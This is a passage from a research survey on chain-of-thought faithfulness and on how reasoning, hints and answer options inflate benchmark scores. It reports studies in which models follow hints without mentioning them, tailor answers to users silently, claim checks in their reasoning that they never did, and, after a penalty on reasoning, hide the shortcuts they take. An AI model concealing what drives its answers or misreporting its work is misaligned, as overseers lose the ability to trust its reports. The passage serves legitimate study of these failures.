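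In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested whether models given a worked solution follow its steps or its stated answer. Garcia gave models the reference solutions to GSM8K problems with the last third of each corrupted. For a small Qwen model, the corruption lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line first. In another test, the steps were right but the closing line was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63% to 100% of the time, while one with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time.

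This fits with Wang and Wei's finding that models perform well without an answer line. With the line removed and the steps intact, Garcia's small Qwen model still got 96% right. Small models seem to use a stated answer if there is one and otherwise derive it from the steps. But when the models in Garcia's study wrote their own solutions, they had settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A model may therefore need the steps to write a solution even if it ignores them when reading one.

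Comparing chains that a model wrote itself is a better way to study the effect of writing. Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter and longer chains that followed the same plan. Accuracy stayed essentially the same with the extra text for the reasoning models that developers had trained independently. Longer chains did help some of the other models, but the gain was associated with extra checking of the work rather than with length itself.

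## Does the model's answer depend on the steps it wrote?

A model's answer depends on individual written steps mainly when the question is hard for that model. In one set of tests, a planted error led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in about 4% of cases on school word problems and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard. But a model that recovers from a planted error may still have needed to write out steps, because it can redo the work after the error.

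### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed tests that much later work builds on. They had a chat model with 175 billion parameters write chains of thought for multiple-choice questions, usually about four sentences long. Then they changed the chain in one of four ways:

- They cut it off after a given sentence and asked for the answer.
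- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest again.
- They had a model reword the beginning, then let the original model finish.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

One question asked what share of an imaginary people own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. When a planted mistake changed 24% to 20% in its written steps, it calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, even though the correct 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

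The table gives a dependence score for each task. The score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Dependence (cut) | Dependence (mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
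| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A model's answers can depend on the steps it wrote even when those steps don't improve accuracy. On LogiQA, steps raised accuracy by only 1 point, but dependence on them was higher than on any task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, steps changed many answers and lowered accuracy by almost 5 points. Steps can correct some answers while making about as many others wrong, so a CoT gain near zero doesn't show that the answers were independent of the steps.

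Rewording the chain left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every task, so the exact wording probably didn't carry hidden information. Dots never raised accuracy.

The team also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, the chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, the chain changed answers less often as the sums got easier or the models got larger. Lanham and colleagues suggested that someone who needs a faithful explanation may have to use a less capable model. The models they tested are long out of date, but later studies also find that answers depend less on the chain when the questions are easier.

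### Accurate models have fewer answers to change

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examines the measure used in the comparison of model sizes. The measure is how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and a high share is taken as a sign that the chain is a post hoc explanation. But a high share can also come from a weak model that picks option A for every question.

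To correct for this, they shuffled the options and asked again without a chain. They then divided the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain by the share on which it picked the same letter after shuffling. Suppose two models each give the same answer with and without a chain 90% of the time. One nearly always picks A, so it keeps its letter after shuffling 90% of the time and scores 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The other usually picks the correct option even when its letter changes, so it keeps its letter only 30% of the time and scores 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

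Across Llama 2 and two other model families, the corrected score had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), while the uncorrected score had hardly any (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure captures faithfulness. Part of the correlation comes from the correction itself, since an accurate model has to change its answer letter when the correct option moves.

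However, the ARC Easy results raise the same concern. The model was right 96% of the time both with and without steps, so at most 8% of questions could have a wrong answer in one or both conditions. The model gave the same correct answer to the rest both times, so the steps could not have changed more than 8% of the answers, however closely the model followed them.

High dependence is also limited evidence that a chain is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the dots test that counts a chain as faithful if replacing it with "..." changes the answer. A changed answer shows that the chain affected the answer, but the chain can still leave out other things that affected it. Lanham and colleagues claimed only that each of their tests helps rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful.

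### Planting an error and making the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how difficulty affects what a model does after an error in its chain of thought. They took chains of at least three steps that had led a model to the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard they used errors in the text, such as ruling out the correct option or confidently asserting a wrong one.

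The table shows how often the error carried through to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

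For Gemma and Llama, errors in the written steps led to wrong final answers more often on the benchmarks where the model was less accurate. The third model, a small reasoning model, usually recovered from the errors on all three benchmarks.

GSM8K is easier than the other benchmarks, but it also had a different type of error. To separate the two, Jia and Mu planted text errors in GSM8K solutions and numerical errors in solutions to multi-step arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. These are Gemma's results:

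| Type of error | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The harder task raised the rate by 60.6 points for numerical errors and 12.1 points for text errors. Varying the size of the numerical errors changed the rate by at most 4 points. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

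The 98.8% figure makes the result look cleaner than it is. On multi-step arithmetic, the type of error made a 46-point difference. The regression also ranked that task as the hardest of four levels, although text errors carried through less often there than on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole. The spread in rates within MMLU, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, is more convincing because the question format and the types of error stayed the same.

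Even that spread may have little to do with reasoning. A model that has low confidence in a fact may give an answer that follows a confident wrong statement about it, whether or not the model normally uses its written steps to reach an answer.

Scoring mistakes also raised the figure for BIG-Bench Hard. When two people checked a random sample of the continuations, they found that errors had carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%. The benchmarks stay in the same order, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU is probably smaller than the main results suggest.

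### A model that recovers may be redoing the work

If a model can keep writing after an error, its answer may still depend on the written chain even when it recovers. Jia and Mu take recovery as evidence that the chain did not determine the answer, but that doesn't follow in this case. For example, if the planted step in the penguin problem states that a third of 36 is 10, a model may correct this to 12 and continue, and its answer may depend entirely on the 12 it wrote.

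Recovery therefore shows only that the answer didn't depend on the step the researchers changed. We can't tell from the study how often models openly corrected the error, because the share of recoveries counted as silent, with no open correction, ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions given to the model that labelled the replies.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found that reasoning models often write more when they recover from disruptions to their chain of thought. They planted mistakes, random characters and unrelated text in the chains of nine models with up to 32 billion parameters, using only problems that every model had solved. The models nearly always recovered. Just after a planted mistake, they wrote expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", more often than usual. Planted mistakes also made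 the chains 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, not counting the inserted text.

The expressions of doubt seem to help. On logic problems, when the researchers switched a chain to an unrelated topic near its beginning, adding "Wait" after the switch raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points on average. Rewording a chain lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, because it removed most of the doubt and the models then continued in the same confident style. Lanham and colleagues had seen almost no effect from rewording in their older model.

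Recovery also depended on which model continued the chain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65% of problems when it continued its own damaged chains, and on 67% when it continued those of the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ recovered on at least 97%, whichever model had written the chain. This is consistent with models redoing much of the work, though QwQ might have been able to answer many of the questions without any chain.

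Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's effect without planting errors. They let a model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a general remark about checking the setup made no difference, but a later remark that the error might be in the coordinates of point A raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

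Few steps had a clear effect. In the smallest model's chains, about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Nearly every chain on AIME problems had at least one such step, but chains on easier benchmarks such as GSM8K were less likely to have one.

This method finds the points where a solution could have gone another way, so it can miss steps that the answer depends on. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a good model that restarts just before "48 / 2 = 24" will write that line again almost every time. The step then seems to have no effect, even though every continuation uses the 24. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can score zero under their method.

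### Where the chain prints the answer

When Jia and Mu made models continue from an error, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning did more damage (a rate of 33.5%) than errors three-quarters of the way through (22.5%). That makes sense if later steps build on earlier ones.

Tests on finished solutions can give the opposite result. When Garcia gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model corrupted GSM8K solutions, errors in the last third severely reduced its accuracy, but errors in the first or middle third did not. Removing the closing answer line made that loss 19 times smaller, so the last steps had seemed important mainly because they included the answer.

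A further experiment combined correct or corrupted steps with a right or wrong answer line. The same model scored 95% with corrupted steps and the right answer line, but only 40% with correct steps and a wrong answer line. The position of the line also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, and 2% of the time when it came in a header above the question.

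Older tests that corrupted finished chains therefore partly measured the effect of where the answer was printed. This is less of a problem for Lanham and colleagues' tests, because cutting a chain usually removes the printed answer, and after a planted mistake the model writes a new answer. It may be a problem for some of Jia and Mu's text errors, which state a wrong answer that the model could copy.

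Garcia proposes three controls for studies of this kind:

- give the model the question alone, to confirm that it needs the chain;
- record where the chain states the answer;
- corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

If the answer always appears in the same place, the researcher should also repeat the test with the answer line removed. This change can itself lower accuracy. For one 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the line with a neutral sentence cut accuracy from 61% to 27% before any corruption, which makes that model's other results hard to interpret.

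The effect is weaker in larger models. Corrupting the late steps lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 17 points when the answer line was present, but by only 2 when it was removed. A 32-billion-parameter model solved all 100 problems without the line, and corrupting any third of the solution lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. It solved only 30% of the problems from the question alone, so it must have used the intact parts of the solution on many of the rest.

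### When the model settles on its answer

Another way to test dependence is to check how early the model can give the right answer. Garcia stopped the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after each step of its own GSM8K solutions and asked for the answer. It was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three. With the full solution it reached 56%, so the steps clearly contributed to this model's accuracy.

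Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, predicted the answer from that activity.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer.
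- Another model read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before a reader could tell the answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The text tracked the internal prediction closely in DeepSeek-R1, but less closely in GPT-OSS. Among smaller DeepSeek models tested on MMLU, the probe could generally predict the answer earlier in the larger ones.

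A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model has settled on it. Stopping the chain early is a better test. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the chain once the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy, so the model didn't need most of the text it wrote on MMLU to reach its answer. Some of the text did reflect reasoning, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in chains where the probe's prediction also shifted sharply.

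Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made a similar comparison at each step in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated how strongly the model's internal state favoured the correct answer and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they flagged, the model kept writing while the internal estimate barely changed. Replacing the text of such steps did not measurably change accuracy.

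In 85% of those cases, the internal estimate had not settled on the answer two or more steps before the text gave it, which suggests that these models did not usually reach the answer early. Steps also tended to raise accuracy most on the tasks where the text and the internal estimate agreed least, though that pattern relied heavily on one planning benchmark. If the pattern holds, a chain can help a model reach an answer without accurately showing when the model reached it.

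Du and colleagues describe many problems as effectively solved before the response begins. In their smallest model, the share of responses that were likely at every point to end correctly rose from 24% to 61% when thinking was switched on. But they let the model write as much as it needed after each restart, so a high chance of success at the beginning shows that the model can probably solve the problem in writing, not that it already has the answer.

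Some researchers intervene on the network itself. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the internal activity at the chain's positions with activity from a run without a chain. This had no specific effect on two factual questions and a moderate effect on two of three logic problems. The study is only a pilot, with eight questions and a model of half a billion parameters.

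Outsiders can't run most of these tests on leading commercial models that hide their raw chains, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The largest models in these studies are open-weight and no longer at the frontier.

### What low dependence means for a score

On an easy question, a model may be able to answer before it writes any steps, or to recover from almost any mistake in them. Its steps are then a poor explanation of the answer, because it would have given the same answer with different steps or none. The model may still be reliable on that question. A model that still answers 12 to the penguin problem after someone corrupts its steps solves that problem more reliably than one that follows the corrupted steps to a wrong answer.

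LaMDA got that problem right by luck, because its method happened to work for those numbers. Evaluators can detect this kind of luck by changing the numbers in the question, but not by changing the written steps.

A score therefore still measures how often the model answers correctly, even if its answers depend little on the steps it wrote. The score is inflated if it is presented as the share of questions the model solved through those steps. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 could often have stopped early and given the same answer, so its accuracy there would greatly overstate that share.

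A model whose answer depends heavily on the steps it wrote isn't necessarily reasoning well either. Gemma and Llama followed planted errors most often on the benchmarks where they were least accurate, and a more capable solver would have caught more of those errors.

Evaluators also can't assume that a model that recovers from errors in its written steps would score as well without writing them. Gemma-2-9B recovered from 96% of the errors planted in its GSM8K solutions. Garcia's Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters solved at most 10% of GSM8K problems from the question alone. These are different models, but one model could easily show both results if it needs to write out its working and can correct errors in it.

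## Do cues in the prompt settle answers that the steps then justify?

A cue in the prompt can settle a model's answer, and the model often writes steps that justify the answer without mentioning the cue. Most experiments showing this add cues that point to wrong answers, which lower the score. Only cues to right answers can inflate a score, and multiple-choice tests contain some of these cues. For example, GPT-5 picked the correct option on 55.7% of a set of school science questions when given only the answer options.

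### Planting a cue

Changing the written steps tests whether an answer depends on them. To find out what else it depends on, researchers leave the steps alone and add a spurious cue to the prompt, meaning something that points to an answer but has no bearing on the problem. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5, Claude 1.0 and tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One version works like this:

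- The researchers reorder the options in every worked example so that the correct one always has the same letter, such as (A).
- They ask a new question and let the model write its steps.
- They compare its answer with the one it gives when the examples are in ordinary order.
- They read the steps for any mention of the pattern.

In another version, the prompt suggests an answer. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options and never mentioned the reordering.

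nostalgebraist (2024), in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of the design. It tests a simple picture in which the question leads to the steps and the steps lead to the answer. If cases differ in a cue that changes the answer but never appears in the steps, that picture leaves something out. The steps may still have done some work, because a cue can also steer which arguments the model writes down.

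### Hints given to reasoning models

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried similar hints on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, another hid it in fake metadata, and a third told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The basic measure is

disclosure rate = (answers that switched to the hinted option, with steps that mention the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hinted option).

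The team also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude disclosed the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The chains that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training the model to solve hard mathematics and coding problems made it disclose hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, and in most test settings it mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

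These two models' disclosure rates were at the low end. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Models acknowledged an answer suggested by the user 53.9% of the time, but one they had supposedly given earlier only 35.5% of the time.

A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning text and 28.6% of the final replies, so someone who can read only the reply will miss most of them. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so small differences between models or between studies don't mean much.

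### Cues that arrive through tools

Models that act as agents also pick up cues from emails, notes and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions with no correct answer. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue was the user's political leaning, such as liberal or conservative.

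The cue came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers then checked whether the steps recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than checking for a mention. If f is the share of answers that follow the preference and v is the share of those whose steps record the decision, the share that follow it silently is

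f(1 − v).

With f at 50% and v at 40%, for example, 30% of all answers would follow the preference without saying so.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and also less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored changed this gap by at most 7 points. Tests that put every cue in the user's message may therefore make models look more open than they are in agentic work.

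The answers matched the user's preference only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Some of those matches may be coincidence, even though Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue. If the preference had no effect on an answer, it was correct to leave it out of the steps.

### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

A model can also be biased toward an answer without a cue in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second question reversed the first. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

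Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 runs. It also answered No to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, although the correct answer is Yes. In the example the researchers show, its reasoning steps compare the hemispheres for the original question, but when the question is reversed, they state that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

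The team asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points;
- on the whole group of similar questions, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points;
- the question it did worse on had its correct answer on the other side from that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
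| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking (1,024 tokens) | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the team removed ambiguous questions. The lowest rate, just two pairs, is also partly due to caution. With a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens, Claude gave at least one "unknown" answer on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with 64,000 tokens. Its unfaithfulness rate was slightly higher with the larger budget because it sometimes made up reasons for a Yes or a No.

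Reversing a question may also simply change which facts the model recalls. In the typical model, only the stated facts, such as a film's release date, changed in about half of the unfaithful pairs. But in 18% the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which different recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly predict the leaning from the network's internal activity before it wrote any steps.

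A leaning toward No does little to inflate scores on a balanced test, because the model gains points when the correct answer is No but loses them when it is Yes. It would raise the score on a test where most correct answers are No.

### Right answers with a gap in the argument

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unmentioned shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. They used 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers and kept only solutions with the right final answer. A model then flagged steps that were clearly illogical but that the answer relied on, and the researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

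One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in non-thinking mode, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the response contains no such examination.

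When models retried problems on which they had taken one of these shortcuts, they took one again in 65% of runs, against a baseline of 18.8%. For all three developers tested, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary one. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify their own bad steps as illogical when asked separately, though this doesn't show that they had detected the problem while writing.

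The Putnam cases are more directly relevant to scores than the yes-or-no pairs. Each earns full credit, which inflates the score if someone reads it as the share of problems the model can prove.

### When a cue raises the score

Suppose a model gets 60% of a test right unaided, and a cue to the right answer corrects half of its mistakes, raising its score to 80%. The new score overstates how well the model would do without the cue by 20 points. If its steps mention the cue every time, the overstatement is easier to spot but just as large.

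A cue in the prompt can inflate a model's score without inflating the gain from CoT. If the cue adds 20 points both when the model writes steps and when it answers directly, those points cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The cue inflates the gain only if it helps more when the model writes steps.

Models may also be least likely to mention cues that point to right answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on a set of logic puzzles, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In some of those cases, the model may not have used the hint. The evaluation group METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, points out that a model may fail a question once and then solve it unaided on a second attempt. A right answer that matches a hint is therefore weaker evidence that the hint influenced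 the model than a wrong answer that matches one.

### Answering without the question

Even without a planted hint, the options in an ordinary benchmark can give the answer away. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions, and had them answer directly. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The biggest margin was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct options and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped.

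To test for memorisation, the team showed the models each question with the correct answer repeated under all four letters. A model could pick the right letter only if it had seen the item before, and the models hardly ever beat the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, the models also did worse when judging options one at a time than when choosing among four, which suggests that they compared the options with one another.

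In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with and without written reasoning on 12 newer models and three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the whole question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely improved its options-only score. Most of the gain from reasoning therefore doesn't seem to come from cues in the options.

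On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, cues in the prompt may even hide some of the gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. When answering directly, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R scored about as well without the question as with it, so their direct scores could have come largely from the answer options. When they used reasoning, seeing the question helped noticeably more. If a cue raises only the direct score, the measured CoT gain is too small.

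Some strategies were crude. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose among a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question. It picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. The question was which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

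More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When they guessed the question on an ARC item and chose the right option, their guess matched the original question 83% of the time. Balepur and colleagues argue that such inferences take real skill, so a high options-only score doesn't always mean the test is flawed. However, they identified the strategies from the models' written reasoning, and for the reasons this section has described, they treat that reasoning as soft evidence. An options-only score shows only that clues are available, and a model that can see the question may not need them.

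### Reasoning with the options in view

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested whether models use the answer options when they also have the question. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied whether a model saw the options before reasoning, after reasoning or not at all.

If a model can answer a share F of the questions in free text and guesses blindly among k options on the rest, it should score F + (1 − F)/k on a multiple-choice version. The team's measure of exploitation, E, is the amount by which the actual multiple-choice score M exceeds this:

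E = (M − 1/k) − F(k − 1)/k.

A model that answers 60% in free text should reach 70% with four options. If it scores 80%, E is 10 points.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. But large models scored significantly higher on multiple choice than in free text when they could reason with the options in view. The gap persisted when the researchers matched each free-text answer to the closest option, so strict marking of free text doesn't fully explain it.

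Answer options can inflate the CoT gain as well as the score. To solve x³ + x = 30 in free text, a model has to find the solution itself. Given 2, 3, 4 and 5 as options, it can substitute each in turn and stop at 3, because 27 + 3 = 30. This takes a few written steps, which CoT allows. Those steps may be valid and faithful, but the score still overstates how well the model solves equations, because users don't normally supply candidate answers.

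E also includes some legitimate knowledge, because a student who can rule out two wrong answers will beat blind guessing even if they can't produce the right one. So E is better read as the benefit of having the options than as the amount of cheating.

Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce the excess. Replacing some options with "No other option is correct", which was sometimes the right answer, did reduce it, because the list no longer always contained the specific answer. On some tests, the options give away much more. Raman and colleagues cite a simple decision tree that got almost 80% on TruthfulQA without access to the questions.

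### Is it unfaithful to leave out a hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose steps failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Then they sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. If c of n sampled chains mention it, that chance is

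1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n.

With the professor hint, the figure for one Gemma model approached 90% at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual markers, the figure hardly rose with more samples. The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its chains has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who reads a single chain from that model will usually see no mention of the hint.

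Their causal analysis is more convincing. It found that a hint could influence the answer partly through the steps, even when the steps didn't mention the hint. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to write down facts that favour one option, which then lead it to choose that option. Such steps contribute to the answer, so they aren't purely a post hoc explanation.

Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include only the critical causes of an answer, not every internal computation. A hint that changed the answer seems to be one, so steps that don't mention it still leave out something important. The two sides agree on much of the evidence but differ over how much an explanation may omit.

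*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests another reply, which starts by asking why a chain of thought would mention anything. A model benefits from writing down intermediate results that it can't compute in one pass, but it can use a hint in the prompt such as "the answer is A" without mentioning it.

METR tested this idea with 131 clues. Some stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation or solving a small puzzle. The team used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. In 21,272 runs with clues that the model couldn't use without written steps, the team found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

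That standard is looser than Anthropic's. A model given the clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2 could claim to have seen the sum in a dream and still pass, because it visibly works out the answer as 23. When METR applied a stricter standard that required acknowledging the clue, the model often failed to mention even complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make models use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

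This result is only partly reassuring for benchmark scores, because the cues most likely to inflate them are simple ones, such as a leaked answer letter or an odd option out, which a model can use without writing anything. METR did find that another model, o3, could usually tell from the steps alone whether a run had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. But if only 100 of 10,000 solutions used a leaked answer, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so each flag would need checking.

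### Penalising what a model writes

Developers can accidentally make this kind of checking harder. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

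An evaluator who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Evaluators also can't assume that two versions of a model disclose their shortcuts at the same rate, because a change in training can alter both how often the model takes shortcuts and what it writes about them.

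## How often do right answers rest on wrong steps?

How often right answers rest on wrong steps depends on how hard the problems are and what counts as a wrong step. When three leading models from early 2026 solved hard physics questions, 16% of their right answers came with a false step, but only about 1% depended on one. A small model trained on synthetic word problems relied on invalid steps for 0.5% of its right answers when the problems were as long as the longest in its training, and for 31.6% when they were longer.

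### What answer-only grading misses

Grading only the final answer gives full marks to solutions that are right by luck, such as LaMDA's solution to the penguin problem. Two errors can also cancel out. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a model could reach the correct answer, 72, by writing that half of 48 is 26 and that 48 + 26 is 72. A model can also guess, or generalise from one or two cases, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the Putnam problem.

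A stricter measure is accuracy with valid steps, the share of questions on which the answer is right and the steps are valid. If A is ordinary accuracy and u is the share of right answers with invalid steps, accuracy with valid steps is

A(1 − u).

Some researchers instead report the share of flawed solutions that still end in the right answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a supplied text, puts it at 49.5%. In some of these solutions the model relied on memorised knowledge instead of the text, and in others it corrected itself later. This share can be high even when few right answers are unsound. If only 2% of all solutions contain a bad step, for example, very few right answers can have one.

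### Steps that a program can check

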